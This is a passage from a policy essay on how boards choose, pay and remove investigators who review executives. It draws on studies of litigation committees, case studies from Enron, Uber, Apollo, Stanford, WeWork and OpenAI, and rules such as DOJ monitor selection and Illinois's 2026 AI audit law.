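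A later and larger study by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, is less encouraging. It covers 384 cases from 1990 to 2015. Committees filed a report in 60% of them. Of those reports, 73% recommended dismissal and 20% recommended pursuing or settling at least some claims. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards management, partly because 40% of all the cases settled, for a median of about $6 million.

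The results may differ partly because the studies count different things. A committee that negotiates a settlement might never file a report, so it would appear in Myers's 30% but not among the reports in the later study. We also can't infer bias from a high dismissal rate without knowing how many claims deserved dismissal. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that defence lawyers may use committees mainly to get rid of weak cases.

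The study tried to get around this by comparing states. Courts in some states defer to committees far more than Delaware's do. Committees recommended dismissal least often in Delaware and more often in the most deferential states. If similar cases reach committees in both places, which the study has to assume, committees are tougher when they expect a judge to question their work. That fits with the Gujarat results, where repeat checks were one of the changes.

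### Would a law firm risk its name?

The usual reply is that a major law firm's reputation is worth far more to it than one client's fee. A firm known for whitewashing could not sell its reviews to anyone who needed to be believed. A board that wants to reassure sceptical investors or regulators also has a reason to pay for a firm known to be strict. There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

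How well reputation keeps reviewers strict depends on who decides whether they get more work. In Gujarat, plants chose their auditors, so auditors also had reason to become known for leniency. Law firms get these assignments from boards and their advisers, not from the public, which has the most use for a strict reviewer. Some boards want a searching inquiry, but others want a respected firm to help end the matter quietly. A firm can appeal to both by investigating thoroughly and writing a mild report.

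Outsiders also need a way to find out that a review was bad. With credit ratings, investors can see whether a bond defaults. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* reports that the three leading agencies paid by issuers kept investment-grade ratings on Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers until days before those companies filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcies showed investors that the ratings had been wrong. When a law firm clears an executive and the evidence stays confidential, outsiders may never find out whether the review was wrong.

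Litigation sometimes provides a check on reviewers. Altman's texts about the new board came out through Musk's lawsuit, and a firm that expects its interview notes to end up in court will be careful about what it leaves out. That protects against the more blatant failures, such as ignoring an incriminating document, but much less against a narrow reading of the review's scope or a choice between two defensible descriptions of the same conduct.

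Fear of exposure also deters only people who know they are doing something wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. A partner who sincerely believes the executive deserves the benefit of the doubt won't see a reputational risk.

Reputation probably keeps established firms from faking a review, but it is a weak guarantee that the review will be strict, particularly if only the board will read the findings.

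### From smokestacks to chief executives

The size of the Gujarat effect should not carry over to a review like OpenAI's, and the 29% figure is not an estimate of how often law firms' findings are false. The Gujarat auditors were cheap and often seem to have skipped the work, neither of which is true of WilmerHale. The general lesson about incentives carries over better, because the auditors changed their reports when the way they were chosen and paid changed.

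The two kinds of review also differ in who hires the reviewer. In the Indian audits, the polluting plant pays the firm that audits it. In a governance review, a committee uses the company's money to hire a firm to review the executive. If that committee is really independent, the executive has no hold over the reviewer. If he helped select its members, or they fear what his departure would do to the company, the situation is closer to the Indian one, though none of these studies measures how much closer.

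The ratings study found a small average shift, but a small shift can matter more in an inquiry into one person. A bond rated a fifth of a category higher pays slightly less interest. A review of a chief executive often ends in a yes or no, and in a close case a slight bias could decide whether he keeps his job. The shift in ratings also appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, and few clients have a greater stake in an opinion than a company whose investors and staff want its chief executive to stay.

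Litigation committees are the closest match to governance reviews because their members are directors judging people they work with. These committees do sometimes reach adverse findings. But if they are more lenient when judges defer to them, governance reviews, which no judge has to approve, should be among the more lenient. That is an inference from lawsuits, and a government investigation or hostile press may put a board under plenty of scrutiny even without a judge.

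### What a clearance is worth

When a review clears an executive, a reader has to judge the executive and the reviewer at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the executive is equally likely to be innocent or guilty before the review. A careful reviewer clears 90% of innocent executives and 20% of guilty ones, while a lenient reviewer clears 95% of the innocent and 70% of the guilty.

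Suppose each reviewer examines 200 executives, half of them guilty. The careful reviewer clears 90 innocent people and 20 guilty ones, so 82% of the 110 cleared executives are innocent. The lenient reviewer clears 95 innocent people and 70 guilty ones, so only 58% of the 165 cleared executives are innocent.

| | Careful reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of innocence before the review | 50% | 50% | 50% |
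| Chance of innocence after a clearance | 82% | 58% | 67% |
| Chance of guilt after an adverse finding | 89% | 86% | 88% |

The last column is for readers who can't tell which reviewer they have and think each equally likely. Together the two reviewers clear 275 executives, of whom 185 (67%) are innocent. The lenient reviewer grants 165 of those clearances, so a clearance should also make readers suspect a little more that the reviewer is lenient.

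An innocent executive is worse off when readers can't verify that the company hired the careful reviewer, because they will be only 67% confident in his innocence instead of 82%. He therefore has a strong reason to want a reviewer whose independence outsiders can check.

The choice of reviewer makes a bigger difference to readers who start out more suspicious. If they think there is a 20% chance of innocence before the review, a clearance from the careful reviewer raises it to 53%, while one from the lenient reviewer raises it to only 25%.

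The example also assumes that a clearance answers the question people were asking. The published finding on Altman did not, and a finding like that should change readers' views less than the table suggests, whoever wrote it.

How strongly an adverse finding indicates guilt depends much less on the choice of reviewer. The careful reviewer finds against 80 guilty executives and 10 innocent ones, and the lenient reviewer against 30 and 5. An executive is therefore 89% likely to be guilty if the careful reviewer finds against him, and 86% likely if the lenient one does. A lenient reviewer seldom finds against anyone, so his adverse findings are still strong evidence of guilt.

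That holds only for reviewers who lean towards the executive. Suppose that directors who had already dismissed him chose a reviewer who found against 95% of guilty executives and half of innocent ones. An adverse finding would then make guilt only 66% likely, and the executive would be right to complain about their choice of reviewer.

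## Which corporate investigations were believed, and why?

It is easier to find out whether people believed an investigation than whether it was right, because belief shows in whether Congress builds on the findings and whether worried clients come back. Reactions differed widely across five cases from the past twenty-five years, at Enron, Uber, Apollo, Stanford and WeWork. Outsiders relied most on investigators who published enough detail for others to check, including facts the organisation would rather have kept quiet. The fame of the law firm mattered less. Enron had the same deals investigated twice, by a major law firm each time, and got opposite answers.

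### Enron's first investigation

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an employee of the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She was worried about Enron's deals with partnerships that her boss, chief financial officer Andrew Fastow, managed on the side. Some of these deals set up entities called Raptors, which promised to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value. But the Raptors held mostly Enron stock, so Enron was really insuring itself, and the Raptors could not pay if the stock and the investments fell together.

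Lay and Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, asked Vinson & Elkins to investigate. The firm was Enron's regular outside counsel, and Derrick had been a partner there, CNN/Money (2002) noted. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says* reported that the firm had once collected as much as $40 million a year from Enron. Watkins told Lay not to use the firm because it had given legal opinions on several of the deals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight*. Derrick later said that he and Lay saw this drawback but thought a firm that knew the deals could work faster, and that they wanted only a preliminary look.

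The firm reported its findings in a letter to Derrick dated 15 October 2001, which *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints for law students. The lawyers explained that they and Derrick had agreed at the start not to second-guess the advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and not to analyse every transaction in detail. Apart from two Andersen partners, they formally interviewed only people who still worked at Enron. None of these people could name a deal that was against Enron's interests. The lawyers concluded that the facts did not justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, though they warned that the deals' "bad cosmetics" could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

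The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge from its dealings with one of Fastow's partnerships. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Max Hendrick, the partner who reported to Derrick, testified at Lay's criminal trial in 2006 that Vinson & Elkins's relationship with Enron would have forced the firm to withdraw from a more extensive inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times. If his team had recommended one, other lawyers would have taken over and probably examined the firm's own advice. The firm therefore had a strong reason to find that Enron needed no further inquiry, though this doesn't prove that Hendrick wrote anything he did not believe.

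### The Powers report

Enron's board tried again on 28 October, six days after the company disclosed that the SEC was asking questions. It appointed a special committee of three directors who did not work for Enron. It soon added two outsiders to both the board and the committee: William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, and Raymond Troubh. Two of the original members stepped down so that the newcomers would have a majority. The third, Herbert Winokur, stayed, although he had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved deals with the partnerships.

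The Enron committee hired Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which later became part of WilmerHale, the firm that reviewed Altman's conduct. Wilmer brought in accountants from Deloitte & Touche. In about three months, the lawyers interviewed more than 65 people and reviewed more than 430,000 pages. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded in *Report of Investigation* that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million he should never have received. They also found that the board had failed in its oversight.

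The two teams sometimes read the same records in opposite ways. Vinson & Elkins noticed that most approval sheets for the partnership deals lacked a signature from the chairman's office, but still concluded that Enron had generally followed its procedures. The Powers committee could not find sheets for some deals. Other sheets lacked required signatures, and the forms came with the compliance boxes already ticked. Vinson & Elkins also reported that Enron's negotiators answered to executives other than Fastow, but the committee counted at least 13 deals in which they answered to him, directly or through someone else.

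Both teams also questioned Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's former treasurer. Vinson & Elkins recorded that he knew of no deal in which Fastow's conflict had cost Enron money. The committee obtained notes that McMahon said he had used in a March 2000 meeting with Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling. In the notes, he complained of pressure to make a deal he thought was bad for the company. Skilling remembered the conversation differently, and the committee published both versions.

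Troubh and Winokur wrote that the outcome of the first review was "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". Derrick and Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to examine the deals closely or talk to accountants, and the committee found the worst problems with the Raptors only by doing both.

Powers took no part in that judgement because Vinson & Elkins was a major donor to his law school, and Winokur took no part in judging the board. Enron had also given the law school $250,000, and Derrick had served on the board of the school's foundation. The committee disclosed all this in footnotes, along with two unrelated matters that Wilmer had handled for Enron. A year later, similar donations to Stanford helped to discredit Oracle's committee, but the shareholders' lawyers had to uncover most of them.

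CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) linked to the full report the day after the committee signed it. Powers testified to Congress that week. At a U.S. House hearing two weeks after the report appeared, it was treated as confirmation of Watkins's analysis of the Raptors. Very few reviews of chief executives are tested so quickly and publicly.

The committee was easier to believe because Enron was already bankrupt, which left no share price to protect, and because the company had replaced Fastow before the committee existed. But the committee could not compel anyone outside Enron to cooperate, Fastow refused to answer most questions, and Andersen showed the committee only some of its papers. The board had not asked it to examine the causes of the bankruptcy or insiders' share sales. Powers and his colleagues admitted these limits and called their judgements preliminary.

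Wilmer worked on Enron's review and later on OpenAI's, but only Enron's committee released a public report. A firm can do careful work without one, but outsiders could not check OpenAI's review.

### Uber

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging sexual harassment, gender bias and retaliation at the company. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling. The board ordered an investigation of Fowler's claims and of diversity and inclusion at Uber more broadly, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

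That was a much wider scope than Vinson & Elkins had accepted at Enron. Covington & Burling (2017) interviewed employees who had complained, as well as current and former senior executives, and searched databases that held more than 3 million documents. It also arranged anonymous online focus groups where employees could describe the culture. A second law firm examined 215 complaints, and Uber fired more than 20 people as a result, according to Business Insider's *Here's the 13-page report that's shaking up Uber's culture*.

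Fortune's *Uber Board Adopts All Recommendations From Eric Holder Investigation* (2017) reported that the board voted unanimously on 11 June to adopt every recommendation. Two days later Uber released them in its 13-page *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017), but it kept Holder's full report private, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. The recommendations included giving some of chief executive Travis Kalanick's duties to other people. Holder also recommended an independent chairman, a board oversight committee and a stronger chief operating officer.

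Readers could infer that the investigators had found something seriously wrong with how Kalanick ran Uber, but they could not learn which complaints he had known about or whether he had protected anyone. They could therefore believe that the company needed to change without having any evidence about its chief executive's own conduct. One important recommendation also depended on a chief operating officer, and Uber did not have one. Kalanick had announced a search in March, and the post was still vacant in June, according to Fortune's *Uber's Open COO Job in the Spotlight Amid Leadership Void* (2017).

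Kalanick went on leave as the recommendations came out, without saying how long he would be away. He resigned later that month after large investors demanded it. His resignation is weak evidence that Holder's review was tough, since the investors might have forced him out anyway. It also shows that investors do not always protect a founder. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back because they thought the company needed him, while Uber's had come to think Kalanick was hurting the company.

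### Apollo

Leon Black, the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had paid large sums to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At a board meeting one Tuesday morning in October 2020, Black asked the three independent directors on Apollo's conflicts committee to hire a law firm to investigate him. They interviewed several firms and chose Dechert that afternoon, according to Fox Business' *Apollo board panel to review Leon Black's ties with Jeffrey Epstein*. That is so fast that the directors had probably started looking before Black asked.

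Dechert's *Investigation Of Epstein/Black Relationship And Any Relationship Between Epstein and Apollo* (2021) broadly covered Black's financial, business and personal dealings with Epstein, and any link between Epstein and the company. This breadth matters because Black requested the review, and an executive who does so may also suggest the questions. Dechert reviewed more than 60,000 documents and interviewed more than 20 witnesses. Apollo Global Management (2021) published the findings on 25 January, about three months after the committee hired Dechert.

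Dechert found that Black had paid Epstein $158 million over five years. City A.M.'s *Apollo chairman Leon Black quits following review* reported that Dechert found no evidence that Black had taken part in any crime or known of allegations that Epstein ran an international sex-trafficking ring.

Apollo had a commercial reason to publish the report. Bloomberg reported in *Apollo Investors Are Left Waiting for Results of Epstein Probe* that some clients had paused their dealings with the company until they knew the result. A vague announcement might not have brought them back. Two days after publication, S&P Global Ratings judged in *Apollo Global Management Inc.'s Independent Review Results In Leadership And Governance Changes* (2021) that the review had partly reduced the risk to Apollo's reputation. This is some evidence that people in finance believed the report, though S&P earns fees from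 the companies it rates.

The independent directors chose the investigators, but Black had a large part in deciding what happened next. *Leon Black gives up CEO role at Apollo* (Perlberg, 2021) described a plan Black had orchestrated to step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman. He later gave up the chairmanship too, citing his health and the media attention.

In June 2022 Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, reopened the question of Black's payments to Epstein. He wrote to Apollo that $158 million for tax and estate planning seemed far more than Black had paid his other advisers (Wyden, 2022). For several years Epstein had received between $23 million and $26 million a year, while the median chief executive of a Fortune 500 company made $15.9 million in 2021.

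Wyden took the $158 million figure from Dechert's report. Because the investigators had published the amount, he could accept their evidence and still ask whether it supported a more suspicious explanation. He would have had much less evidence to examine if Apollo had announced only that the payments were for professional services. A report that includes the facts behind its conclusion can be useful even to people who distrust that conclusion.

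### Stanford

Stanford's trustees had to investigate the university's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, after news reports in late 2022 questioned the data in scientific papers he had written. The board's chair, Jerry Yang, appointed a special committee led by Carol Lam, a former federal prosecutor who headed the board's audit committee (Yang, 2022, *Statement from Jerry Yang, chair of the Stanford University Board of Trustees*). Yang also joined the committee.

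The trustees said they were running the review so that people who reported to the president would not have to. This did not reassure some critics, because the president, Tessier-Lavigne, was also a trustee, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Stanford hires former federal judge to lead review into president's research* (2022). He was not on the special committee, but one of its members had invested in a biotechnology company he had co-founded. That member left the committee.

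The Stanford committee hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, and his law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. San Jose Inside's *Stanford President Will Resign After Report Found Flaws in His Research* reported that Filip recruited five scientists, including a Nobel laureate and a former president of Princeton. Lawyers can establish who knew what and when, but they are not trained to judge whether experimental data look manipulated. The Powers committee had similarly needed accountants.

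The 95-page report, released on 19 July 2023, found significant manipulation of data in at least four papers on which Tessier-Lavigne was the principal author. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford president resigns over manipulated research, will retract at least three papers* (2023) added that he had failed to correct the problems and had fostered an unhealthy atmosphere in his lab. He agreed to retract or correct five papers, and announced his resignation the same day the report came out. Yang (2023) released the report and the news of his resignation together in *Board of Trustees Statement*.

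The findings also helped him. The most serious allegation was that an earlier investigation had found fraud in a paper he published in 2009, but the panel concluded that no such investigation had taken place. The Free Speech Project's *Stanford president, after resignation, continues withdrawing scientific papers tainted by research misconduct* points out that the panel did not accuse him of committing fraud himself.

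Much of the evidence was in published papers, so scientists outside Stanford could examine it without the committee's permission. The journals also had their own procedures for retracting papers. This makes research misconduct easier to check than a conversation between a chief executive and a director, where the only evidence is usually what the two of them remember.

Even so, the review had critics on the day it appeared. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sources refused to participate in Stanford investigation of president* (2023), some witnesses would not talk to the investigators without a guarantee of anonymity. The newspaper also obtained emails showing that the committee knew of further allegations it had left out. Its reporting suggests that a public report can be accurate but incomplete. Anonymous focus groups like Uber's could have helped frightened employees speak, though an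 investigator testing a specific accusation usually needs to know who is making it.

### WeWork

WeWork's case shows most clearly how an investor's interests can affect a review, although it was about a broken deal rather than an executive's conduct. In October 2019 the office-rental company was running out of money. Its board formed a special committee of two directors, Bruce Dunlevie and Lewis Frankfort, to consider rescue offers. One came from SoftBank, which together with its Vision Fund already held 27.1% of WeWork and had named two members of WeWork's board.

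The deal they signed required SoftBank to supply new money and to offer up to $3 billion for shares held by WeWork's co-founder, Adam Neumann, and other stockholders. SoftBank also gained the right to name five of WeWork's ten directors. By March 2020, SoftBank and the Vision Fund together owned just over half of the company, according to Bouchard (2020) in *In re WeWork Litigation*.

On 1 April 2020 SoftBank cancelled the share purchase, arguing that several conditions had not been met. Six days later Dunlevie and Frankfort's committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name, even though SoftBank could name half of WeWork's board.

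The Delaware Court of Chancery recounted that SoftBank asked the board to disown the lawsuit, and that WeWork created a second committee six weeks later. The board voted six to two to appoint two new directors for two-month terms. They had to decide whether the first committee had ever had authority to sue. After a two-month investigation, they concluded that it had not, and WeWork asked the court for permission to withdraw the suit.

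The question was reasonable, because the board had formed the first committee to evaluate financing, and suing the company's largest investor went beyond that. But a board on which SoftBank had great influence created the second committee, which reached the answer SoftBank wanted.

Bloomberg's *WeWork Asks Judge to Dismiss SoftBank Lawsuit by Two Directors* (2020) reported that William Chandler, the first committee's lawyer, told the court that the new report repeated arguments "spoon-fed" by SoftBank's lawyers. Chandler had once been the court's chief judge, but here he was arguing for the other side.

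On 14 December 2020 Chancellor Andre Bouchard refused to let WeWork withdraw its lawsuit against SoftBank. He reviewed the second committee's work by the standard Delaware courts use for special litigation committees, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee's Motion* (2020) and Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Dispute Between Competing Special Committees*. In a separate ruling the same day, Bouchard let the breach of contract claim proceed but dismissed the claim that SoftBank had breached fiduciary duties. Neither ruling decided whether SoftBank had broken the contract.

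Powers also joined Enron's board solely to investigate, as a speaker at a second U.S. House of Representatives hearing noted, and he severely criticized that board. Being new to a company is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer's independence. Powers and Troubh set out to explain what had gone wrong, whereas WeWork's temporary directors had to decide whether someone else's lawsuit could continue. WeWork's two-month appointments also illustrate why Markel and Fedner want new directors to stay on after an inquiry.

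The first committee survived because WeWork needed a judge's permission to end a lawsuit, but a company usually needs only a board vote to replace the committee reviewing its chief executive.

### The cases compared

Enron has two rows in the table because its investigations differed so much. The row for WeWork describes its second committee.

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Scope | Written report | Publication | Consequence | Later check |
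|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, Vinson & Elkins (2001) | General counsel and chairman | Whether Watkins's letter justified a wider inquiry | Letter to the general counsel | Not at the time | No wider inquiry | Powers report, Congress, 2006 trial |
| Enron, Powers (2002) | Board, which gave new directors a majority | Deals with Fastow's partnerships | Yes | Full report | Evidence for Congress | Congressional hearings |
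| Uber (2017) | Company and its board | Fowler's claims and workplace culture | Yes | Recommendations only | Fewer duties for Kalanick, who went on leave | Difficult, because the findings stayed private |
| Apollo (2020–21) | Independent directors, at Black's request | Epstein's dealings with Black and Apollo | Yes | Dechert's findings | Black gave up both posts | Senator Wyden's questions |
| Stanford (2022–23) | Committee of trustees | Papers that list the president as an author | Yes, 95 pages | Yes | President's resignation, retractions | Journals and student newspaper |
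| WeWork (2020) | Board, after SoftBank objected to the lawsuit | Whether the first committee could sue | Yes | Through the court case | Request to withdraw the lawsuit | Judge's refusal |
| OpenAI (2023–24) | Committee led by two new directors, both on Altman's proposed board | Events around his removal, plus some wider issues | None, according to The New Yorker | Committee's summary | Altman rejoined the board | Musk's lawsuit, but no second review |

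A few famous cases can show how reviews succeed or fail, but not how often. Reviews that quietly clear an executive rarely leave enough documents to study, just as committees that settled lawsuits seldom appeared in the court rulings that Myers distrusted. Five of the seven reviews in the table also ended badly for the people or practices they examined, which probably reflects what becomes news more than how boards normally behave.

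An adverse result doesn't prove that the reviewers were independent. A board that has already decided to remove its chief executive may hire someone to supply the reasons, and investors who want a new leader may welcome a harsh report without reading it closely. The Powers committee could easily blame Fastow, since Enron had already replaced him. Its criticism of the board counts for more because two of the three committee members would have found it easier to spare their fellow directors. The best reason to trust the committee is the evidence it published, such as the missing signatures on the approval sheets, which readers can compare with Vinson & Elkins's account of the same deals.

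## Who should select, pay and be able to remove the reviewer?

The safest arrangement is for someone outside the company to choose the reviewer from a list that the company does not fully control. The company still pays, but it cannot cut the budget partway through or dismiss the reviewer without giving that outsider a reason. US prosecutors already use a similar arrangement when a company settles a criminal case. California and Illinois passed three laws on AI auditing in 2026, and all three let AI companies choose their own auditors.

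### Directors without a stake

Most boards choose the reviewer themselves. Each director lists any ties to the executive, to the company's investors and partners, and to businesses the executive partly owns. Directors with significant ties leave the discussion, and the others interview law firms and vote. Apollo's independent directors hired Dechert within hours of Leon Black's request for a review.

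This is quick and cheap, but it works only if enough directors have no ties and somebody checks what they declare. Delaware judges can check, but only if a case reaches them. Adding new directors for the review doesn't help much if the executive helps pick them, as Altman did.

At OpenAI today, the Foundation's board could give Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sole authority to choose the reviewer. They are the two Foundation directors who have no vote on the board of the business.

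Directors also have to keep working with a chief executive who stays on after the review, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose the reviewer.

### A shortlist from which an outsider chooses

When a company settles a criminal case, the US Justice Department sometimes makes it accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks that the company is fixing what went wrong. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) describes how the department's Criminal Division, which Galeotti headed, picks a monitor.

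About 20 business days after signing the settlement, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have no interest in the company and no relationship with its officers or directors, and that they have not worked for it in the past two years. Prosecutors interview all the candidates. They can reject any or all of them and ask for new names within another 20 business days. If the company seems unwilling to offer anyone acceptable and the delay is doing harm, prosecutors can draw up their own list for the company to consider.

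The prosecutors then recommend one candidate to a standing committee of four officials, including an ethics specialist. The committee votes, the head of the division reviews the decision, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve it. The head of the division cannot pick or veto a monitor alone, and the officials involved must certify that they have followed the conflict-of-interest rules. The department's Antitrust Division has a separate policy, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025), which also covers cases where the division only recommends a candidate to a court or its probation office.

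All these approvals make it hard for a prosecutor to do a friend a favour, but they do less to stop the company from filling the list with lenient firms. Suppose ten firms could do the job and the company knows which ones are lenient. If it proposes the three most lenient, prosecutors can get no better than the eighth-toughest of the ten. If it has to propose five, they can get the sixth-toughest. Prosecutors may reject the whole list, but they first have to notice what is wrong with it.

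Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, required the company to propose three candidates and to promise not to employ the monitor, the monitor's firm or anyone assisting the monitor for three years after the job ended. Galeotti shortened that period to two years and added cost to the grounds for choosing between candidates, so a candidate who plans a thorough and expensive job could now lose to one who promises less.

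The outside authority may also lose interest, and any method that relies on it would then stop working. Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears*, a post on a trade blog, counts only seven monitors appointed under President Biden and eleven in Trump's first term. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) covers several monitorships that the Justice Department ended early. In March 2026, the department stopped requiring a monitor for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

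A governance review usually has no prosecutor anyway. The company would have to agree on somebody else to choose, such as a retired judge.

### Appointment by an official

In a large US bankruptcy, the company may lose all say over the reviewer. Under the Bankruptcy Code, a judge can order the appointment of an examiner to investigate how the company failed and whether its managers committed fraud. The US trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, then picks someone with no stake in the case, subject to the judge's approval.

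Some judges used to refuse these requests. The Code tells the court to order an investigation "as is appropriate", and these judges thought this let them decide whether to have one at all. They worried about cost because, as Mintz (2024) explains, the bankrupt company's estate pays the examiner, which leaves less for creditors. Others, such as a committee of creditors, were often already investigating the same events.

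The Third Circuit's *FTX Trading, Ltd. v. Vara* (2024) ended that practice in the federal courts below it, including Delaware's bankruptcy court. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022, the US trustee, Andrew Vara, asked for an examiner, and the bankruptcy judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision on 19 January 2024, holding that "as is appropriate" describes the kind of investigation and does not make the appointment optional. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Third Circuit Says Bankruptcy Courts Have No Discretion to Deny Examiner Motions*, the judge must order an examiner if someone asks for one and the company's debts exceed $5 million.

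The judge still decides how long the inquiry lasts, what it covers and how much it may cost. A judge who thinks examiners waste money could therefore obey the ruling by ordering a small, short inquiry.

One subject for the FTX examiner was whether the company's main bankruptcy lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, had conflicts of interest, according to Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024). A company is unlikely to hire someone to investigate its own law firm's conflicts. Enron gave its first investigation to a law firm that had advised on the deals being investigated.

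British financial regulators can order a review of a firm that is still in business. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can require the firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", often an accountant or lawyer, whom the regulator has nominated or approved. The regulator can also appoint the skilled person itself, and the firm pays in both cases. Direct appointment makes the reviewer more independent, because a firm that hires the skilled person is still that person's client. It requires a regulator with the power to appoint and enough knowledge of the industry to choose well.

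### Strikes and random draws

Parties to an arbitration often choose the arbitrator by taking turns striking names from a list until one is left. Suppose an executive and the executive's accusers choose a reviewer this way from five law firms, A to E. The accusers prefer the firms in that order, and the executive prefers them in reverse. The accusers strike E, the executive strikes A, the accusers strike D, and the executive strikes B, which leaves C.

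Each side can block the firms it fears most, but neither can keep striking until only its favourite is left, as an executive with an unlimited veto could. However, strikes are no use if all five firms are lenient, so it matters who writes the list. The second set of strikes must also go to someone who disagrees with the executive, because a friendly board would remove the same kind of firm as the executive does.

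A reviewer chosen by random draw has no reason to please anyone to get the job. The Gujarat experiment used a random draw as part of the package that cut false reports. But if one of five approved firms is poor, it has a one in five chance of being chosen. That risk matters more for a review of a chief executive, which will probably happen only once, than for a yearly audit, where another firm may do better the next year. A draw is also a bad way to match a firm to an unusual case.

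### Ties and later work

Whoever selects the reviewer needs to know the reviewer's past and expected clients, including the company's investors and the executive's other businesses. For example, a law firm that earns little from OpenAI may earn a great deal from Microsoft, an OpenAI investor.

Expected future work is harder to detect because there may be no contract yet. Polite required monitor candidates to promise that neither they nor their firms would discuss future work with the company during the job or for three years afterwards, unless the head of the division agreed in writing. Galeotti dropped that promise from the list of required certifications, though the company still has to promise not to hire the monitor for two years.

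A strict ban on working for an AI company's investors would be difficult to apply. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together employ many large law firms, and few would give up such clients for one review. It seems more realistic to ban the reviewing firm from later work for the company or the executive, and to require it to disclose what it earns from investors. Whoever selects the reviewer can then turn down a firm that depends heavily on one investor.

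### Money

The company almost always pays, so it is more useful to ask who controls the bill. Under Galeotti's rules, a monitor has to accept a cap on hourly rates and submit a budget for the whole job. Before each phase starts, the monitor must send a new estimate to the prosecutors and the company, and the prosecutors must approve it. The monitor cannot collect more than the approved estimate without written permission. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the cost limits among the memo's most notable changes.

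Galeotti wrote these rules mainly to save companies money. In a governance review, a budget also protects the reviewer, because without one, the company could stop paying if it disliked where the inquiry was heading.

To prevent that, the company can put the money into an account held by a third party before the first interview. If the lawyers expect the work to cost $8 million, the company might deposit $10 million and let the outsider who chose the reviewer decide whether to release the last $2 million. The lawyers bill by the hour, and the company gets back whatever is left. A flat fee would be simpler, but the firm would earn more per hour by doing less work, and nobody would repeat its interviews to check them.

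### Removal

A company should be able to remove a reviewer who hid a conflict of interest, leaked confidential evidence or cannot finish the job. It should have to give its reason in writing and let the reviewer respond, and someone other than the executive's colleagues should decide on the removal. The Criminal Division's settlements must describe how to replace a monitor, and a replacement goes through the same selection process as the original.

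A promise to fire a law firm only for cause may be hard to enforce, because lawyers' professional rules generally let a client dismiss its lawyer at any time. But the company can agree to terms that discourage firing the firm and make it visible. The engagement letter could require the company to notify the outside selector within a day and let the selector tell staff. The contract could also leave the remaining budget in the account to pay for a replacement.

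The same protection should cover the committee that hired the lawyers. Otherwise, the board can try to get around that committee by creating a second one, as WeWork's board did.

### What the new AI laws require

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires a company to hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent yearly audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

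The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits starting in 2028. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit and explain how it manages them.

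The audit section does not stop a developer from replacing its auditor the following year, and it bans financial ties only between the auditor and the developer. An auditor that gets most of its income from one of the developer's investors could qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the bad publicity would probably cost more than the penalty.

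The audit mostly covers whether the company follows its published plan for preventing catastrophes and whether its internal controls work. But the same section of the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. An audit could therefore cover a chief executive's public claim that a model is safe. It probably would not cover the executive's private statements to the board or personal investments.

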